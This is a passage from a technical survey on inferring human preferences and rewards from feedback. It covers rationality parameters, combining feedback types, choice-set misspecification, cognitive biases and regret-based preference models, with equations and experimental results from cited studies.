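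where V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of them and E is the set of values that best suits current conditions. The numbers a, b and w set how strongly the assistant influences the user, how fast it updates its model, and how fast the user learns from experience. If E moves at a constant speed v, the rules imply that the user eventually trails it by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

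With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, which gives the assistant the same memory as a discount of 0.95, the user falls three times as far behind as they would without the assistant. Raising b to 0.5 reduces this to 1.2 times. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants which don't adapt risk locking in old values. Their model assumes that some set of values is best for the conditions of the time, meaning the most socially useful and not the most ethical. Falling behind would be good for someone who is right to resist a change in social norms.

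The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a rational choice weighs the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, so that no single moment has full authority. But someone still has to set the weights, and if the system has shaped the future self, giving that self any weight rewards the system for its influence to some degree.

Keswani and colleagues think the answer depends on why a person's preferences changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help separate reflection from fatigue in a study like theirs. It would help less with Bob, who could give sincere reasons for his new beliefs but may have learned those reasons from the system.

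## How noise differs between types of feedback

Even when someone's preferences are clear and stable, some types of feedback are better evidence of those preferences than others. A novice who demonstrates a task badly may still judge attempts at it well, so the feedback model should give more weight to their comparisons than to their demonstrations. The standard Bradley–Terry model can't do this because it fixes the rationality parameter, β, at 1.

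### Where the choice rule comes from

Suppose a person picks one option c from a set C, and r(c) is its reward to them. All we know about their mistakes is that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many different choice probabilities p(c) fit this description. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the ones with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out probabilities that still give the right average. This adds no further assumption about how people err. We therefore maximise

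$$-\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c p(c)\,r(c)=r_{\max}-\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_c p(c)=1$$

If β and μ are the Lagrange multipliers for the two constraints, setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives

$$-\log p(c)-1+\beta\,r(c)+\mu=0$$

So p(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), and dividing by the total gives the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

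With two options, this is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), which is Bradley–Terry with an adjustable β. Each β corresponds to one average shortfall. For three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| β | Picks the worst | Picks the middle | Picks the best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.15 |

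The derivation makes the rule a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow it. For any positive β, the rule makes a mistake less likely the more reward it loses, which needn't be true of someone with a systematic bias.

### Different option sets

Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to feedback that doesn't look like a choice. They define the set of options the person could have chosen and a grounding function, which translates each option into the behaviour it stands for, since only behaviour has a reward.

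| Feedback type | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two behaviours shown | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour they could have shown | That behaviour |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot's arm | Any push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
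| Stopping the system | Stopping it or doing nothing | Staying in place from then on, or finishing the planned movement |

The grounding function can also account for some of the complications in earlier sections. For example, it can map criticism to the behaviour the trainer expected, which fits the finding that people judge a virtual dog against its past performance.

If each piece of feedback is independent of the others once we know the reward, their probabilities multiply:

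$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\beta_i r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c\in C_i}e^{\beta_i r(\psi_i(c))}}$$

Here ψ is the grounding function, and each piece of feedback has its own option set and its own β.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants to protect a rug or save time. Halting is worth 0 and going round the rug is worth 1 to either kind of owner. Crossing the rug is worth −2 to an owner who wants to protect it and +2 to one in a hurry. The robot starts to cross and the owner stops it. With β = 1 for stops, an owner protecting the rug would do this 88.1% of the time and one in a hurry 11.9%, so the stop multiplies the odds that the owner wants to protect the rug by 7.4. The owner then compares the two routes and picks the one round the rug. With β = 2 for comparisons, the probabilities of this choice are 99.8% and 11.9%, which multiplies the odds by a further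 8.4. Together, the stop and the comparison multiply those odds by about 62.

Treating errors in different types of feedback as independent is a strong assumption. A tired owner might both stop the robot too readily and compare routes carelessly. These errors have a common cause, so a model that assumes they are independent will be overconfident.

### What a wrong β does

Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1. A user gives comparisons with β = 2, but is less reliable when rating responses one at a time, with β = 0.5. For the ratings, we count how often the better response gets the higher score. A model that assumes β = 1 for both infers two different gaps:

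| Feedback type | True β | The better response wins | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2 | 88.1% | 2 |
| Ratings | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.5 |

If the model has to fit a single gap to both comparisons and ratings, the result depends on the proportion of each. The fitted gap is 1.77 if 90% of the data are comparisons and 0.61 if 90% are ratings, regardless of how much data there is.

This can change which response the model ranks higher. Suppose the user values brevity and warmth equally, with a gap of 1 for each, but the data on brevity are all comparisons and the data on warmth are all ratings. The model estimates that brevity matters four times as much as warmth. Given a short, cool answer and a long, warm one, it predicts that the user will pick the short one 82% of the time, although the user has no preference between them.

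With the right β for each type, both kinds of data give an estimated gap of 1, and the model weights them appropriately. In this example, one comparison provides as much information about the gap as seven pairs of ratings, by the usual statistical measure (Fisher information).

Comparisons alone can't determine β, because the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the gap in reward between the two responses. A user with β = 2 and a gap of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 0.5 and a gap of 4. Adding ratings of the same responses shows that β is four times as high for comparisons as for ratings, but doesn't determine either value.

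One solution is to fix the scale of the reward, for instance by requiring the weights on its features to form a vector of length 1. If a model that assumes β = 1 fits weights of 1.6 and 1.2, their vector has length 2, so rescaling it to length 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a β of 2. But the model can then no longer distinguish someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully from someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly.

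### Calibration with a known reward

The other solution is to observe people pursuing a reward that the developer already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tell people what to aim for, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes it most probable:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta\sum_i\Big[\beta\,r(c_i)-\log\sum_{c\in C_i}e^{\beta r(c)}\Big]$$

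If someone picks the better option in 88 of 100 comparisons with a known gap of 1, the estimate is log(88/12), or about 2.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward gave each of four colours a value. A simulated person gave five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops as feedback for each of four known rewards, then five more for an unknown reward. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, and 1 means behaviour no better than random.

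When feedback was noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. Fitting β also helped with demonstrations from a simulated person who was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. No single β describes such a person exactly, but fitting one reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11. A model given the exact biases reached 0.05.

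Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option whose reward is lower by 1. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if the model assumes β = 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes β = 10. If β is set too high, a single mistake can therefore make the model assign almost no probability to the true reward. If β is too low, the model learns too little from each answer, but its best estimate can still be right. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when in doubt. However, in the brevity and warmth example, setting β too low for comparisons also distorts the trade-off, so this advice is safest when all the feedback is of one type.

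Seven people then took part in a user study on the same kind of grid. For each of five rewards shown on screen, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each path spent on each colour. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

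The fitted β gave significantly better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the system could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The study shows that β can differ between feedback types for real people, but it had few participants and an awkward interface, so the sizes of the differences may not apply elsewhere.

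Calibration is also harder outside a game. A developer can tell a player that red tiles are worth three points, but can't assign a rater a taste in chatbot answers. The developer could ask raters to choose as if they cared only about brevity, but raters may make fewer mistakes applying a simple rule than weighing up what they want. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to estimate β in practice is still an open question.

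### Which feedback to ask for

Given β for each feedback type, a system can use it to decide what to ask next. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the reward, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining the reward. But their experiment assumed people never make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that even when β is the same for all types of feedback, demonstrations are more informative at high β and comparisons are more informative at low β.

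A demonstration is a choice from a huge set of behaviours. A skilled person uses that freedom to reveal preferences the robot wouldn't have thought to ask about, but a clumsy person is likely to produce one of the many behaviours that reveal little. A comparison limits the person to two options, and the robot can pick a pair that differs in an informative way. The answer gives at most one bit of information, but even a clumsy person can give a useful answer.

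A wrong β can make a system ask the wrong questions or give the answers too much weight. In one simulation, the default β was 1 for all three types of feedback, but the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. The main harm was that the system asked the wrong questions, because the default understated how reliable comparisons were. In another, the default was 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The system still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but gave them far too much weight.

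The person's choice of feedback type may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a small correction wouldn't have been enough. But the person may not know that the robot accepts corrections.

### Learning from several types at once

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three ways to combine feedback types. A developer can convert them all into one type, such as comparisons, or link them all to a shared reward, as Jeon and colleagues do. A developer can also use them for different purposes, such as learning the goal from one type and safety limits from another.

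In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) first trained a separate reward model for each of six types of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between two such groups. The ten tasks covered walking and swimming robots, a robot arm and driving, with 10,000 pieces of feedback per type.

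With perfect feedback, the two description-based types generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. The test wasn't entirely fair, because a description gave the model the reward for a single typical step, while a rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps and the model had to infer which ones mattered. Descriptions would also be difficult to collect from people.

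The researchers then added random errors to the rewards behind the feedback, with a spread of 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward's range. They cut off errors that would have left the range, so the actual noise was considerably below these levels. Descriptions were the most robust. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell further for ratings and comparisons. It fell less for demonstrations, but started lower.

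Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially for corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it stopped the reward model from relying too heavily on pairs that were nearly equal. Another possible reason is that noise limits the gap between predicted rewards. When labels never conflict, widening that gap always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss.

These results depend on how the researchers simulated mistakes. Noise in the comparisons mostly reversed choices between nearly equal options, whereas a real rater may also misread the question or press the wrong button. For demonstrations, the researchers altered the recorded positions and actions without simulating what would have happened next. A developer therefore can't use these experiments to choose β for each type of feedback.

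Metz and colleagues also averaged the six reward models. The combined model matched the best single feedback type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably fix this.

Some of the same researchers later replaced averaging with a single shared reward. The system of Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and adds up the log-probabilities of all the feedback. For comparisons and demonstrations, it uses versions of the Boltzmann rule. For ratings, it uses an ordered scale with learned thresholds ψ:

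$$P(\text{rating}=k)=\sigma(\psi_k-R)-\sigma(\psi_{k-1}-R)$$

Here R is the total reward of the behaviour. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so moving from 4 to 5 can take a larger increase in R than moving from 3 to 4.

The model of stops differs from the one in Jeon and colleagues' framework, where the person weighs up what the robot is about to do. In MAVRL, the supervisor loses patience as mistakes accumulate. If they haven't already intervened, the chance that they stop the system at step τ is

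$$1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big)$$

where Δ is how much worse an action was than the best one available, ρ sets how quickly the supervisor forgets, and λ sets how easily they intervene. With λ and ρ both at 0.5, a mistake of size 2 followed by one of size 1 leads to a 63% chance of a stop at the second mistake.

Baur and colleagues tested the method on three small grids and three standard control tasks, again with simulated feedback. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. In the first two columns of results, each type of feedback supplied a fixed amount of data, so using all four types provided much more data. In the last two columns, the total amount was the same regardless of the number of types.

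| Task | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Balancing a pole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

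On the grids, much of the benefit of using all four types came from having more feedback. Splitting a small budget four ways did no better than the best single type on one grid and did worse on the other two. Choosing the right pair sometimes worked much better, with demonstrations and ratings together scoring 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one. Learning a shared reward was clearly better than averaging separate models, which scored only 54.9 on the cliff grid with the larger amount of data.

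β and the other noise parameters determine how much weight the method gives each feedback type, although the paper presents the method as removing the need to set these weights by hand. In the main experiments, the model had the correct parameter values. Baur and colleagues also tested an incorrect value by generating comparisons with β = 0.01, which makes them almost random, while the model assumed β = 5. With comparisons alone, the score on the sparse grid fell from 80 to 20. With all four feedback types, it fell only from 100 to 90, because the other feedback compensated.

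Demonstrations were the exception. When their true β was 0.1 and the model assumed 10, the score with all four types fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and to 50 on the sparse one, even though each model had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. This is probably because a demonstration contributes a separate factor for every action in it, so the model overestimates the evidence from each action. A developer who can calibrate only one feedback type should probably choose demonstrations.

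### When the assumed options are wrong

Even the correct β doesn't help if the model is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper, larger pack infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

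Suppose the robot is deciding whether the shopper prefers the flashy pack or the cheap one, with a reward gap of 1 either way. With β = 1, each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by 2.7, so five purchases multiply them by 148. But a shopper who never notices the cheap pack would buy the flashy one whichever they preferred, so their purchases are no evidence of preference. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the error, because the robot reaches the same odds after 50 purchases.

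*I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes a similar problem with demonstrations. An inexperienced user tries to show a robot how to carry a cup upright but can't stop the cup from tipping. If the robot assumes the user could have kept it level, it infers that they wanted to spill the drink, for any β above zero. The paper's remedy is to err towards underestimating what the user could have done.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids containing lava to compare different kinds of error in a robot's assumptions about which options a person chose from. Many errors made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The researchers also proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either option set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. In that case, a wrong assumption is as likely to make the robot confident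 in the right reward by luck as to mislead it.

The worst results came when only the robot thought the best option was available, and the person had options that the robot didn't know about. The person's best available choice could then be the worst one on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

In one test, a small misunderstanding made the robot's policy much worse. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every path had to end there, so they demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered avoiding the lava by never reaching the goal, and had rejected this option. The resulting policy earned 0.67 less reward than one based on the correct set of options, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

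Comparisons are safer in this respect because the system chooses the options. But the rater may not have read both responses to the end, and the system doesn't observe whether they did. A supervisor with a stop button also has only two options, to stop the robot or let it continue. If the supervisor leaves the room, they can no longer press the button, and a robot that doesn't account for this will treat their silence as approval.

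A robot can easily tell that its model of a person's options is wrong when the person does something the model had ruled out. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default. If the model instead includes an option the person never had, their choice may look normal, and the robot would have to ask, for example, whether they had seen a cheaper bag of peanuts.

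## Systematic biases and whether they can be learned

The rationality parameter β describes how often a person picks the worse option, but it does not describe errors that always go in the same direction. For example, a short-sighted person consistently undervalues later rewards, and a rater who takes length as a sign of effort overrates every long answer.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose two raters both prefer a short answer to a long one by a reward gap of 0.5. One makes only random errors. The other also adds 1 to the reward of whichever answer is longer, so the apparent gap is −0.5. Bradley–Terry training then gives these estimates, with one standard error:

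| Comparisons | Random error only | Random error and a length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 ± 0.21 | −0.50 ± 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | −0.50 ± 0.02 |

More data brings the first estimate closer to the truth but makes the model more confident in the wrong answer for the second rater. Adjusting β doesn't help, because any positive β rescales the estimate without changing its sign.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, warn that reward models may favour longer or more polite responses whatever their content. They gave a reward model four extra inputs: a response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. This raised the model's score for telling preferred from rejected responses from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. But length still contributes to the reward, so a policy can be rewarded for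 it even if raters only mistake length for quality.

Researchers can study such errors with simulated raters. The benchmark B-Pref (2021) includes raters that make mistakes, skip comparisons between very similar or very different clips, or give more weight to what they saw last. For example, a clip with rewards of 3, 3 and 0 has a higher total reward than one with 0, 1 and 3. A rater that halves the weight of each earlier step scores the clips at 2.25 and 3.5, so it usually picks the worse one. Lindner and El-Assady consider B-Pref a promising step, but object that its simulations are not based on research into cognitive biases or on human data. A method that does well on B-Pref can tolerate the errors it simulates, but people may make different ones.

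### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A bias does less harm if the feedback model includes it. In fact, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines how a rational agent values a situation s:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

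Here P is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum becomes a noisy choice | Random error, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| Likely outcomes become even more likely | Illusion of control |
| Good outcomes become more likely | Optimism |
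| Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| γ is lower, or planning stops after a few steps | Short-sightedness |
| The highest reward replaces the sum of rewards | Attention to only the most intense moment |

Irrational behaviour can be informative because it may vary more with the reward. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 10, so their choices show only which option is better. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 10, so their choices also show how much better it is.

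Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A system that knew how far ahead the driver planned gave the true reward a typical probability of 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 25%, no better than guessing, for those who planned seven.

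In small random environments, every bias except loss aversion made rewards easier to infer than rational behaviour did at some strength, given enough data, but many other strengths made inference harder. The benefit also depends on using the right feedback model. When a system treated people with systematic biases as Boltzmann choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they never consider the larger one farther away. A system using the Boltzmann model would infer that the two rewards are similar in size.

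Systems that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than systems that used the Boltzmann model. The same was true of systems that modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor γ when the person actually stopped planning after a few steps. All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues also note that a system needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

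### What behaviour alone can't show

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system cannot learn both a person's reward and their biases from behaviour without further assumptions. The paper represents a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

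Consider someone who orders tea whenever they could have tea or coffee:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the best option | Orders tea |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the worst option | Orders tea |
| 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the reward | Orders tea |

All three explanations fit perfectly. The general proof is that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the system knows what they would do in every situation. Without assumptions about the planner, the possible harm is also large, because whatever the system does, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

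Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the person's behaviour, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. A planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is close to that minimum, since it adds only a few instructions to the program for the behaviour.

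A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. The problem remains even if the realistic explanation is short, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions. The reversed explanation describes a person who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it. Adding a penalty for computing time doesn't solve the problem either.

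Assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour do help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. A developer might assume, for example, that people are usually close to rational, or that their rewards are known in some tasks.

Information about how a person decides could also help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win, and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The same action is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. An observer could distinguish them from the steps of her reasoning, but only if the observer knew what each step meant.

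This result doesn't contradict that of Chan and colleagues, who gave the system a correct planner. It means that behaviour alone can't supply one.

### Learning a bias from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, producing behaviour from a map and a reward. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, then tried two further assumptions.

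One method assumed that the rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The other method assumed that people are close to rational. It first trained the planner to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. One was rational, five were biased, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learned model predicted the rational demonstrator's actions on new maps.

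| Method | Reward, all demonstrators | Reward, rational demonstrator | Actions predicted, rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start with a rational planner, then adjust | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

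The last row shows the practical effect of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The model that made no assumption about rationality or known rewards predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. High accuracy on held-out behaviour is therefore no evidence that a system has separated what people want from their mistakes.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the reward lost by using a neural network as the planner. An exact planner that assumed near-rational behaviour obtained 98.1% of the reward for the rational demonstrator, and did better than both learned planners for all five biased demonstrators without noise. But it obtained only 8.7% for the noisy version of the rational demonstrator, and averaged 71.9% overall. For a developer who doesn't know how noisy people are, the learned planners were the safer choice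 in this test. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, which may reduce the loss from learning a planner, but assumptions are still needed.

### How errors in the human model carry over

No feedback model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

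An arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but who, under certain rewards, strongly favours the exact actions in the dataset. These actions cover such a tiny range that they barely affect the person's overall behaviour, but they are the only ones the system has observed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to match the dataset exactly.

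The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Let θ be the true parameters of the reward and θ̂ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

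where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the right side averages the difference between real and modelled behaviour over the situations the person encounters. Halving that difference halves the bound on the squared error.

For specific biases, the bounds can be very loose. Suppose a person chooses among four actions with rewards of at most 1, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 while the model assumes 0.99. The theorem then limits the average difference in behaviour to 720, too large to guarantee anything useful. The result shows that a better human model should help, but not how good the model needs to be.

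Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined data and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of human models, ranging from near-optimal to an exact copy of the imitation policy. The error fell steadily as the human models became more accurate. This was a favourable test, because the reward had only one unknown number and the most accurate model came from the players' own data.

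The bound also compares the person with the model under the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't know. A model can predict behaviour well by combining the wrong reward with the wrong planner, as the model that learned from scratch did in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Checking the human model therefore requires some tasks with a known reward, as calibrating β does.

### Regret in place of summed reward

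Some apparent biases may come from the usual assumption that people choose between clips of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, this regret is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

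where V* is the total reward that the best policy would obtain from that point on. The person then compares the regrets:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big)$$

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and each step has a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip 50% of the time. Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time.

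Knox and colleagues also describe two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher summed reward because the car hasn't hit anything yet, although most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this in some settings, such as when every clip has only one step. They also collected real people's preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted the preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and led to policies that matched people's interests more closely.

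The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful when a novice judges an expert task. It also assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, and so would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it won. The two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Comparisons of complete answers to a single question arguably meet these conditions, so the choice of model should matter more for robots and long conversations.

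If people do compare regret, a conventional system learns an action's advantage and treats it as the action's reward. Advantage here is measured against the best policy instead of the agent's usual behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates the consequences of this mistake.

A developer could also change how people judge so that their judgments fit the model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express preferences about either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they express. *Influencing humans to conform to preference models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tests this idea by training people to follow the rule that the learning method assumes. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest training people to give short-sighted demonstrations,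 since these can be more informative. Training could replace an unknown bias with a known rule, but it can't help with clicks, chat logs or other feedback from people the developer never meets.

### A separate β for each response

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of judgements that look biased, without trying to change the raters. One of its examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

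A language model reads the question, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\tau-D)\big)$$

where τ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and τ was 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. Someone who answers the Linda question correctly still gets a high β, since the score depends on the choice and not only on the question.

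Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated the raters, who preferred the biased answer in three of every four comparisons.

For one question with three biased choices and one correct choice, fixing β at 1 gives a fitted gap of −1.1, which favours the biased answer. With β at 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the same four labels give a gap of about +2.5, which favours the correct answer. But if the language model confuses the two answers, its mistake strengthens the bias.

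After training on these rewards, the models answered questions from the test set:

| Correct answers | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| β set for each response | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. Neither other fixed values of β nor random values did better than β = 1. On BRU, which had only 21 test questions, a β that depended on the question but not on the choice scored 9.4%. When biased and correct labels were equally common in CogBias, setting β for each response raised accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7%.

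The results depended heavily on the language model that judged the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every CogBias type that the judge detected at least 85% of the time, and by no more than 1 point for the four types on which its performance was close to chance. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples for each type to check whether the judge's scores ran in the wrong direction, and reversed them if so.

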